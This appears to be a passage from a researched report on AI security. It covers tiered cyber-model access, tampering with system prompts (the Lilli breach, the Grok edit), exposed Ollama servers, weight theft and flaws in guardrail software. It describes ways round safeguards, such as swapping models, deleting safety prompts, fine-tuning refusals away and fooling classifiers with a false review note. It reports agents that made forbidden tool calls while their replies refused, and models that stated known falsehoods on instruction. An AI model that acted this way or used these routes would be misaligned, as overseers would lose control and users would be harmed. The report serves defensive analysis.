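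OpenAI later said it was building a system to predict whether a user is under 18. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT defaults to the version for minors when the prediction is uncertain. This fails closed, but it doesn't protect minors whom the system confidently misclassifies as adults. *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* (Keegan) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the age estimator misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Those minors would get the adult version without trying to bypass the safeguard.

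This matters more the more the two versions differ. OpenAI's planned "adult mode" would have written erotica, making each mistake worse. The company suspended the plan indefinitely in March 2026 after employees and investors raised concerns about social and reputational risks, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026).

The cyber programmes have also had a verification failure. In August 2026 OpenAI withdrew Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after correcting "a technical issue in our verification process", and apologized for the error. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user complained that a new check had found them ineligible after more than a month of approved access.

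If the second check was right, OpenAI had mistakenly loosened the safeguards for someone who didn't qualify. But the second check may equally have rejected a legitimate researcher by mistake, or the requirements may have changed between the two checks. OpenAI's notice doesn't mention any misuse, and a Blue account didn't unlock much of the most dangerous work.

### Is tiered access worth the risk?

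The case for tiers starts from the overlap between what attackers and defenders need to know. A security team often can't tell whether a flaw is serious until someone has written an exploit for it. If a model refuses to write exploits for anyone, the team has to write them by hand. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers can take a model with published weights and remove its refusals. Refusing everyone would then mostly stop people who follow the rules.

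There is good evidence that these models help defenders. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity and has fixed. The chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't solved after weeks of on-and-off effort. Refusals had also been a real obstacle. OpenAI's previous cyber model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and security researchers complained.

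It is harder to say how much of the benefit depends on removing refusals. In OpenAI's August tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general model, Sol, at turning known flaws into exploits and at judging how severe new ones were. But Sol did better at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, and on a harder exploit test under its standard limits. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue, so most of them may not need an account that would be so valuable to a thief.

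The objection is that tiers collect the most dangerous permissions in a known set of accounts and rely heavily on customers and contractors to protect those accounts. Suppose 40 firms each fill all 75 places in Anthropic's Red Team tier, and each account independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hijacked in a year. The chance that at least one of the 3,000 accounts is hijacked is about 95%. If better logins cut the risk per account to one in ten thousand, that chance falls to about 26%. The per-account risks are made up, but the calculation shows why a company would require a hardware key to use a model. OpenAI has required one for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1.

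The number of outside parties is also growing. OpenAI lets approved partners bring its cyber models into their own security products and services, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes similar work with partners on a later Mythos model. This gets the models to defenders who would never apply for access themselves. It also creates more vendor environments like the one the Mythos group reportedly used to get in. After that incident, IANS's advisers urged closer scrutiny of AI vendors.

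So far, the evidence for the objection mostly concerns access rather than harm. The Mythos group showed that outsiders could reach a restricted model, but they reportedly did nothing dangerous with it. The August error gave some accounts the wrong permissions, with no reported harm. The evidence in favor of tiered access includes vulnerabilities that have been fixed. This comparison probably makes tiered access look better than it is, because companies have good reason to announce their fixes, while a thief using a vetted account would try to look like a security team doing its job.

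Developers can doubt access controls without returning to blanket refusals. Zhuo and colleagues argue that even gated models can leak or be copied, yet they want defenders to build more capable attacking agents. They would confine those agents to audited practice networks and use what the agents find to train others that can only defend. OpenAI also wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), two months before its programme began, that it could not rely on vetted access alone. Monitoring and the remaining refusals still have to work if the wrong person gains access.

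## Write access to system prompts and settings

An attacker who can edit the system prompt can instruct the model as the company that deployed it, whereas a stolen user login only lets them instruct it as a user. The edited prompt affects every conversation until someone restores the original text.

The model can't check who wrote the system prompt it receives. The prompt is ordinary stored text, so its security depends on who can log in to edit it, what each connected program may change, and whether any of those programs has a flaw.

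Staff often adjust the wording of prompts, and storing them in a database lets staff do this without releasing new software. An intruder who can write to the database can change the prompts just as easily. Guo and Cai (2025) point out in *System Prompt Poisoning* that known flaws in an application or its libraries can give an attacker access to the system prompt. Stored settings often also include filter thresholds, the choice of model, and whether an agent must ask before it acts.

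### The Lilli breach

Lilli is an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023 for its own staff. They use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare client work. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, more than 70% of the firm had adopted Lilli by early 2026, and it handled over 500,000 prompts a month.

CodeWall is a start-up that sells automated attack testing. Its founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that he had asked a model to suggest prominent organizations with published rules for outside security researchers, and that it picked McKinsey.

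On February 28, 2026, CodeWall had an AI agent attack Lilli without a login. The agent found public documentation for Lilli's programming interface, which listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Of these, 22 required no authentication. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database and had an SQL injection flaw. CodeWall says the agent had read and write access to the entire live database within two hours. Price said the model use cost $20.

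CodeWall says the exposed data included 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. It also lists 95 prompt and model configurations, covering 12 types of model. The same database contained Lilli's system prompts, which set how Lilli should answer, how it should cite sources and what it should refuse.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey about the flaw on March 1. The next day McKinsey's security chief acknowledged the report, and the firm closed the unauthenticated endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on March 9. Lilli had been running for more than two years, and Price said neither McKinsey's own tools nor its outside testers had found the flaw.

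CodeWall wrote that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single database command. The identity-security group NHIMG notes that CodeWall doesn't say it altered any, and there is no public report that anyone else did. CodeWall counted 95 prompts and model configurations together, and its post doesn't describe testing write access to each one, though some later accounts, including Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), refer to 95 writable system prompts.

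McKinsey published its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) two days after CodeWall's post. The company said it had fixed the problem within hours, and that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement doesn't mention the prompts or any check for changes to them.

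### How much did CodeWall prove?

The flaw seems real, since McKinsey confirmed and fixed a vulnerability, but the extent of the breach is less certain. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian objects that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between data its agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its totals could be row counts rather than records the agent retrieved. Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour claim, because this kind of attack usually extracts data slowly.

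CodeWall lists 728,000 files among the exposed data. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, that the agent saw file names, but that the files were stored elsewhere and were "never at risk". CodeWall says the agent stopped trying to open files once it had found the security problems.

The vulnerable endpoint saved searches, so its database account must have been able to write something. The important claim is that it could also write to the prompts, and for that we have only CodeWall's word. Price says McKinsey's team read and amended the post before publication, which would have given the firm a chance to correct a false claim, but this too comes from Price. CodeWall was looking for customers at the time, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the hack as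 a calling card.

The two men also disagree about whether the testing was authorized. Price regards McKinsey's disclosure policy as explicit authorization to test within its guidelines. Kiledjian replies that such a policy doesn't give outsiders blanket permission to go through a live database, and that nobody has confirmed the policy covered Lilli.

### The edit to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. The edit reached users without any known break-in.

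Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. When users complained, Grok apologized and went straight back to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that by the next day Grok seemed normal again and declined to discuss this and other conspiracy theories.

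xAI said in the statement quoted by IT-Online that the edit had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. Prompt changes at xAI were supposed to go through code review, in which colleagues check a change before it goes live. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that this process "was circumvented". xAI didn't name the employee or explain how they bypassed the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company also didn't say what happened to the people involved.

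If xAI's account is right, the company had a rule about who could change the prompt, but its systems didn't fully enforce it. That is an authorization failure regardless of what the employee wrote.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on each change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It had dealt with a similar case three months earlier. In February, Grok's prompt had shielded Musk and Donald Trump from being named as leading sources of misinformation, and xAI blamed that edit on a former OpenAI employee.

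On May 15 Grok questioned the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this could have been a side effect of the May edit, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. xAI didn't say whether the two were connected.

### What changes when the prompt changes

Neither case shows whether a new prompt would get a model to help with something it was trained to refuse, though several tests from 2026 come closer to showing this.

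Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages, once with no system prompt and once with a near-final version of the prompt for claude.ai, its consumer service. It left its production filters off both times. The model's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time without the prompt and 99.53% with it, so removing the prompt made harmful responses about 11 times as common. Anthropic grades strictly, and many failures were replies that refused the request but then gave practical details on closely related topics.

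The prompt made more difference in long conversations than on single requests. When a simulated user gradually pushed the model on child safety, it behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of conversations without the prompt and in all of them with it. On single requests about the same subject, it scored 99.90% with training alone and 99.98% with the prompt. Anthropic encourages developers who use its API to write their own safety instructions.

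An attacker could also replace the prompt with a hostile one, which is a harder test. Anthropic tracks how susceptible its models are to harmful system prompts, and its June report on Claude Sonnet 5 notes a minor regression from Sonnet 4.6. Its September report found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to by a system prompt, if it judged the harm to be low. That is a serious weakness for a research assistant like Lilli, because the model may judge a false claim in a client report to be harmless.

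Agents depend more heavily on the prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models mock tools for work in fields such as medicine, finance and law, then asked them for data they shouldn't retrieve. The basic prompt described the job and the tools. One version added a paragraph telling the model to check that each action was authorized, and another added one urging it to use its tools freely. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call. Each figure is based on about 750 runs.

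| Model | With safety paragraph | Basic prompt | Urged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 31% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 30% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60% | 23% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57% | 33% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38% | 21% | 50% |

For GPT-5.2, deleting one paragraph raised the share of runs with a forbidden tool call from 27% to 69%. Claude seems much more resistant, but with the basic prompt it used no tools in 74% of runs, and those runs count as safe. Among runs where a model used a tool, each of the six models stayed within the rules at most 24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar explanation, because it made fewer tool calls when told to make more. All six models are now well behind the best available, so the size of the effect may have changed.

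A much smaller edit had an even larger effect in one artificial setting. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 multiple-choice scenarios, each with a record of three harmful steps already taken. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose a harmful next step. Adding one sentence that asked for consistency with the earlier steps raised their rates of harmful choices to 96% and 91%. When the earlier steps were safe, no model's rate exceeded 8% with the same sentence added. Three small models from Anthropic and OpenAI still mostly chose safe steps after harmful ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a harmful step in 14% of scenarios. Among other companies' small models, Gemini 3 Flash chose a harmful step every time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 93% of scenarios. Rodríguez Salgado switched off the models' reasoning where possible, and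 they might choose harmful steps less often with it on.

Prompt wording doesn't always matter this much. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) tests agents that read screens, documents and video, some of which contain forged messages that look official. The original prompts for some tasks encouraged agents to handle such messages on their own. A more neutral prompt removed the instructions to trust the messages and told agents to treat what they saw as evidence. The average attack success rate fell only from 55.2% to 50.6%, so most of the vulnerability evidently came from something other than the prompt.

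### What an intruder can and can't delete

An attacker who can rewrite the system prompt can remove all of the operator's own rules, because they exist only there. A school's chatbot sticks to homework, and a consulting firm's assistant cites its sources, only because of instructions in the prompt. Removing an instruction not to reveal certain data also leaves that data unprotected, unless the software separately blocks access to it.

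Editing a system prompt also removes any protection the original text added to the model's trained refusals. *Mind the GAP* suggests that the prompt can account for most of an agent's caution in using its tools. It accounts for a smaller share of a chatbot's caution, mostly on borderline subjects and in long conversations.

Changing the system prompt doesn't remove the refusals trained into a model's weights. *PsychoSafe* (2026) compares safety prompts with additional refusal training, using harmful requests reworded or translated to get past refusals. A Qwen3.5 model complied with 25.4% of these requests by default, 19.0% with a safety prompt, and 0.0% after further training to refuse. An intruder who deleted the safety prompt would raise compliance by 6.4 percentage points, but would need access to the weights to undo the extra training.

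An outside provider's filters also keep running after someone rewrites a system prompt. Lilli sent some of its work to OpenAI's models, and rewriting Lilli's prompts wouldn't have changed those models or OpenAI's own checks. CodeWall was right to list "guardrail removal" among the dangers, but it would have affected only McKinsey's guardrails.

### Why an altered prompt is hard to notice

Security teams usually look for changed program files, unfamiliar processes and unapproved software releases. Editing a prompt stored in a database produces none of these. The program still fetches text and sends it to the model, and changes to text in a database are routine.

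CodeWall also claimed that modifying a prompt leaves no log trail. Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because a database can record who changed what, and some companies keep earlier versions of their configurations. The claim holds only if a company doesn't keep such records or doesn't read them.

The answers may not reveal the edit either. Users can't normally see the system prompt, and a model can word its answer to the same question differently each time, so one odd reply is weak evidence of an edit. Grok's edit was easy to spot because it made Grok mention South Africa in conversations about dogs and baseball. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern the same day. An instruction to favour one supplier whenever a consultant asked for a comparison would have produced fluent, relevant answers, and each consultant would have seen only a few of them.

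Reading a changed prompt doesn't always reveal that it is harmful. The sentence that changed the models' choices in *History Anchors* contains nothing alarming, so a reviewer looking for dangerous instructions would probably have approved it. The model's replies can also mislead a reviewer. When Cartagena and Teixeira urged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where its final reply was a refusal. Someone checking only the text would have concluded that the safeguards worked in those runs.

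Regular testing can catch some edits. Suppose a company puts 100 harmful questions to its chatbot every night, and the chatbot fails at the rates Anthropic measured for single requests. With the safety prompt in place, the company would see a bad answer about every other night. If someone deleted the prompt, it would see about five a night, and would have a reason to investigate after the first night. The same test would miss an edit that made the chatbot favour one supplier, because none of the questions is about suppliers.

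Comparing the live prompt with an approved copy is simpler, but the company must keep that copy where the intruder can't change it. Publishing prompts on GitHub, as xAI promised to do, shows outsiders what the company means to run, but not whether the live system uses the same text. A matching prompt also doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after xAI withdrew February's edit, which suggests that xAI had other ways of steering the model.

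A changed setting can remove the record that would have exposed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant for internal use, that turned off both the filters' blocking and their logging. No intruder was involved. Anthropic had to look for misuse in the raw transcripts, and its staff found nothing clearly concerning in the ones they read.

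After a break-in, companies usually ask what data the intruder took. Jon Iwry, who wrote Wharton's analysis of the Lilli case, recommends also asking whether the intruder altered the model's behaviour and whether answers given since then need rechecking. Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month, so a change that went undetected for just one week would have meant rechecking over 100,000 answers.

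## Control of the server or the model weights

Rewriting a system prompt changes the model's input but doesn't change the model itself or stop filters on other machines. An intruder who controls the machine that runs the model can change the model as well. When a company rents its model, that machine belongs to the provider. Many organizations and hobbyists instead download a model and run it on their own hardware, often with a free program called Ollama. They then have to do the security work that a provider would otherwise do.

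### From sending prompts to taking the model

Suppose the company behind the study helper drops its provider and runs a downloaded model on its own server, which accepts requests from anyone on the internet. A stranger can then bypass the web application, including its login check, standing instructions and content filter. The model's trained refusals still apply, but there is no provider to notice repeated attempts to get around them or to close an account.

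Many model servers also accept management commands, such as listing, adding or deleting models. If these commands need no login either, the stranger can replace the study helper's model with one that refuses less. The students' questions then go to the new model, so the original model's trained refusals no longer apply. The company's content filter still works after this step because it runs in the web application.

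An intruder who can run code on the model server can usually change the model file as well. A filter on a different machine keeps working unless the compromised server is the one that calls it. Log entries that the server has already sent elsewhere also remain. The model's trained refusals last until the intruder alters or replaces the model file.

An attacker with the same access can usually copy the weights. Rebuilding the server, replacing every key and adding a login won't affect that copy. This matters little to the study helper's owners, because their model was a free download, but a developer whose model isn't public loses control over who can use it.

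### How many servers are open to strangers

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to find out how often this happens. *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

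Far fewer hosts were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts, about 63,000, only once. The 13% they saw more than 100 times, about 23,000, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Home internet connections often change address, so one home computer may have counted as several hosts. Some hosts may also have been decoys like the 14 that Lenhard ran.

SentinelLABS describes the most persistent hosts as "often lacking authentication" but gives no percentage. More than 48% of all hosts listed tool use among their models' abilities when queried, and a server that requires a login wouldn't normally reveal such details to a stranger. As a rough estimate, this suggests that at least 84,000 hosts had no login at the time.

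At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, had a standard "uncensored" system prompt that explicitly removes safety rules. This count is a minimum because the scanners could read only some prompts and detected only standard wordings. It also excludes servers with no system prompt and those running models retrained to refuse less. The share of servers running without safety instructions could be much larger, but the study doesn't estimate it.

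In May 2026 the security company Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). This is higher than SentinelLABS's total for 293 days, even though Cyera's figure is for a single period. Exposure may have grown between the two counts, or the companies may have counted differently.

*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) found only one exposed Ollama server. The scan covered devices at the edges of networks that use IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Most such devices are routers, which rarely run language models, and the researchers warn against concluding that exposure is rare elsewhere. They counted a server only if they found evidence of both Ollama and a model, because an open network port doesn't show what is behind it.

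Ollama is one of several programs that serve models. Yang and colleagues built a scanner that recognizes 75 kinds of AI software, but they leave an internet-wide survey for future work.

SentinelLABS considers tool use the most serious risk because a model that can call tools might run code or read private files for a stranger. Its 48% figure probably overstates how many hosts could do this. In Ollama, the tool label means that a model can request a tool call, but a separate program normally has to carry out the request. The label doesn't show whether such a program is connected.

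A stranger is more certain to gain free computing, as in LLMjacking but without needing a stolen key. These servers mostly lack a large provider's rate limits and abuse monitoring, so the stranger can retry a refused request as often as the hardware allows.

The servers are also hard to shut down. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line networks, which include home broadband, where often nobody has similar control. The researchers couldn't classify the network in 19% of cases. Home internet addresses also appeal to criminals because many websites treat traffic from them as coming from ordinary people.

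### Flaws in the software that runs models

On May 5, 2026, Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that it called "Bleeding Llama", with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. A memory-reading error in the part of the program that loads model files let a stranger obtain data from the server's memory without logging in. NewMaxx lists system prompts, API keys and other users' conversations among the data that could leak. An attacker can use a leaked key to access a model account elsewhere and can learn the model's rules from a leaked system prompt, but the flaw didn't let anyone change a safeguard directly.

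Ollama's developers released a fix on February 25, about ten weeks before Cyera's disclosure. A provider would normally install it for all its customers, but people who run their own servers have to do it themselves. NewMaxx also describes a flaw in Ollama's Windows updater that could let an attacker run code on the computer. The flaw had no patch on May 10, so the advice was to turn off automatic updates. Users who did so then had to check for later fixes and install them by hand.

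These are only two of many known flaws. Yang and colleagues' scanner includes 1,443 rules for vulnerabilities in AI software, including gateways, though that number doesn't measure how many servers are vulnerable. They think the most serious problems in AI software are more often missing logins and leaked credentials or settings than the injection flaws that older scanners look for.

Older scanners may also wrongly classify a vulnerable server as safe, because they compare its version number with the version that fixed a flaw, and some AI projects number their releases irregularly. A flaw in a popular format could affect many servers at once, since 48% of SentinelLABS's hosts had a model compressed in the same way.

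Attackers can also target the model itself. Researchers have shown that altering a model file can change how the model behaves in chosen situations while its other answers stay normal. They have also made running models less likely to refuse requests by corrupting small parts of the memory that holds the weights.

### What a thief can do with the weights

The owner of a hacked server can still restore the prompt, reinstall the model or unplug the machine. Copying the weights is the extreme case because the owner can't shut down the copy. The thief can run it without the original service's filters, logins and monitors. The developer also can't update the copy with better safeguards, a problem that Zhuo and colleagues point out for models with published weights.

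A copy of the model still has its trained refusals, but whoever holds the weights can train it further. Zhuo and colleagues write that fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can break a model's learned refusals at low cost. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and for this point they rely on 2024 work by Qi and others, which used models that are now obsolete.

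A more recent result shows that retraining can greatly reduce a capable model's refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed nearly all of the advanced cybersecurity requests that the company's general model almost never completed. The result doesn't show how much money or expertise a thief would need to do the same, since OpenAI has far more of both than most thieves.

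The cost also depends on the size of the model. A model's weights are made up of numbers called parameters. If each parameter is compressed to four bits, a model with 14 billion of them takes up about 7 gigabytes, which many home computers can hold. At the same compression, a model with a trillion parameters would take up 500 gigabytes, and retraining a model generally needs more memory than running it. Hardware is therefore an obstacle for a hobbyist who obtained a leading company's weights. It would be much less of an obstacle for a government or a large criminal group, which are also the most likely to succeed in stealing the weights.

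If a developer removed certain material from the training data, someone who steals the weights can't recover it by removing the model's refusals. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that removing data helps much in cybersecurity. A capable model can work out an attack it has never read about by reasoning about the system, and a model with tools can look up what it lacks. Missing data may be a stronger limit where the harmful output depends on specific facts or images, as with the explicit pictures that OpenAI kept out of DALL·E's training.

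### Models that anyone can already download

Weight theft can be less serious than it sounds, because developers regularly give weights away. Anyone who downloads an open model can legally get the same control over its weights that a thief has over stolen ones. An attacker has no reason to steal a model if a free one will already do what they want.

This applies to most of the servers that SentinelLABS counted. They overwhelmingly ran a few open model families, most often Meta's Llama, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. A stranger who gets into one of these servers gains computing time and perhaps some private data, but could already have downloaded the model. Counts of exposed servers are therefore a poor measure of how much forbidden help has become available, though they are a reasonable measure of carelessness with model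 servers.

The danger of a stolen model depends on what it can do that the best open model can't. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber turned nearly six times as many Linux vulnerabilities into working exploits as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an open model were as good as Sol at this task, a thief would gain almost nothing on it by stealing Sol, but a great deal by stealing GPT-6 Cyber. Organizations that keep their models behind an API generally offer more powerful ones, according to research cited by Zhuo and colleagues, so closed models are the main concern.

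A stolen model's advantage over open models also shrinks with time, because open models keep improving while the stolen copy stays the same unless the thief can improve it. Keeping the weights safe for a year is still useful even if an open model matches the developer's model by the end of it, because defenders can use that year to find and fix the flaws that the model would have helped attackers exploit.

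The comparison with open models leaves out some reasons to steal weights. Even if the model's abilities are ordinary, an attacker can practise on a stolen copy before attacking the original. A rival company might also want the weights to avoid the cost of training. A developer who publishes weights can first test the model and decide that the risk is acceptable, but a thief may take a model that its developer had decided not to release.

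Zhuo and colleagues are more pessimistic about closed models. They argue that restricting access to particular models does little to prevent misuse overall, because others can build equivalent ones. That may be true over several years, but the argument is weaker for any one model now, since much of the purpose of access restrictions is to delay misuse.

### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to break into some business systems at Anthropic, one of the few companies that own the model weights most worth protecting. Four former staff members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, investors already valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion, and at least three federal agencies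 had hired it.

Cathedral worked under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test the company's systems and report flaws. It published its findings on October 26, and the Washington Post reviewed a draft of its report. By Cathedral's account, its agents found ways into Anthropic's systems within 12 hours through third-party software that Anthropic used for routine work such as sales and administration. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

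Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. The company said Cathedral's agents did not reach customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that they did reach some customers' and partners' business contact details and basic account records (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

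The two companies disagree about how serious the break-in was. Cathedral's draft describes a severe mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. It presents the break-in as a warning to other US companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger one of the country's most advanced companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, hadn't fully followed the programme's rules, and hadn't disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research.

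They also give different impressions of how easy it was. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the "under 12 hours" covers only the successful part of the search, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out. Anthropic also says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

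Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data, so each has something to gain from its version. Neither has named the software makers or the flaws, so outsiders can't check much of the dispute. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation and thought the problems were real and significant. He thought that connecting outside applications to a company's systems is difficult for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Outsiders had also reached Mythos through a supplier's environment six months earlier.

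No public account suggests that Cathedral changed a filter, a system prompt or a monitor, so the intrusion didn't bypass a behavioural safeguard. The Slack messages might have helped someone bypass one, since internal conversations about models could contain much more inside knowledge than the group that reached Mythos had.

Cathedral's AI-assisted attack got into Anthropic's systems without obtaining the model weights, but this is weak evidence that the weights were out of reach. Cathedral says it deliberately limited what it accessed, so a thief might have been able to go further. Its failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are more encouraging, but they lasted only days, and Anthropic's account is the only source for them. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that if a new start-up could do this, China might not be far behind. That comparison depends on access to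 sales and HR systems being a large step towards the weights, which none of the public accounts shows.

Anthropic closed the routes that Cathedral had used, informed federal officials and found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It switched off the affected business software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes. Cathedral's access ended the day Anthropic cut it off, but the cutoff would not have stopped Cathedral from using a copy of the weights if it had taken one.

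## Flaws in gateways and guardrail software

Content filters and gateways are programs, so they can have bugs. An attacker who finds one may not need a stolen key or a copy of the model's weights to bypass them. The industry usually calls these checks guardrails, a term that covers filters, limits on tools, and rules that customers write for themselves.

An ordinary software flaw can make a guardrail fail even if its filter classifies content perfectly. Suppose a programmer adds a feature for summarizing worksheets to the study helper but forgets to connect it to the content filter. Worksheets then go to the model unchecked, while typed questions still pass through the filter. Or suppose the filter covers everything but responds too slowly on a busy evening, and the application sends the answer without waiting. A flaw in the page where staff edit the filter's rules would be worse if it let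 a stranger run code on the server, because an attacker could then use the filter itself to break in.

Some gaps in coverage are documented. For example, Microsoft says that Azure's filter doesn't process the prompts or outputs of audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. People find other gaps only when they test the whole product.

### What government testers found

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many forbidden requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from this work. OpenAI responded to some by training its classifiers further, but others required changes to the product's engineering or to how OpenAI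 enforced its policies.

By testing the product end to end, AISI also found configuration flaws that let harmful content enter or leave it without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed them by changing the configuration. Better classifiers would probably not have helped, because the problem was how the product used them. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the reports involved such flaws. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, separately found ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

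The testers had help that a criminal wouldn't have. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. Towards the end of testing, a universal attack on the full set of safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried to develop one. This is reassuring about jailbreaks, but much less so about configuration flaws, which can keep content from triggering moderation and so raise no flags.

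AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the unusual access but leaves the companies to report the findings, so the public account of the configuration flaws comes from OpenAI itself.

Anthropic published a matching account the same day, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It covers the two institutes' tests of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Most of the weaknesses it lists involved disguising requests, such as by writing them in cipher, and had little to do with configuration.

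Early versions of Anthropic's classifiers could accept a false note in the text claiming that a person had already reviewed it, and then let the content through. This resembles an older kind of mistake, such as a web shop letting customers mark their own orders as paid. Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them, and Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address that whole class of weakness.

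### Election answers and the developer interface

A safeguard can also be missing from a route when nobody is attacking. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of seven AI services. The test covered 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. McQue (2026) reported on the results for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

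*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an NPR story, reports that in October, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Claude's rate was one in three. Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of their research through its API, the interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

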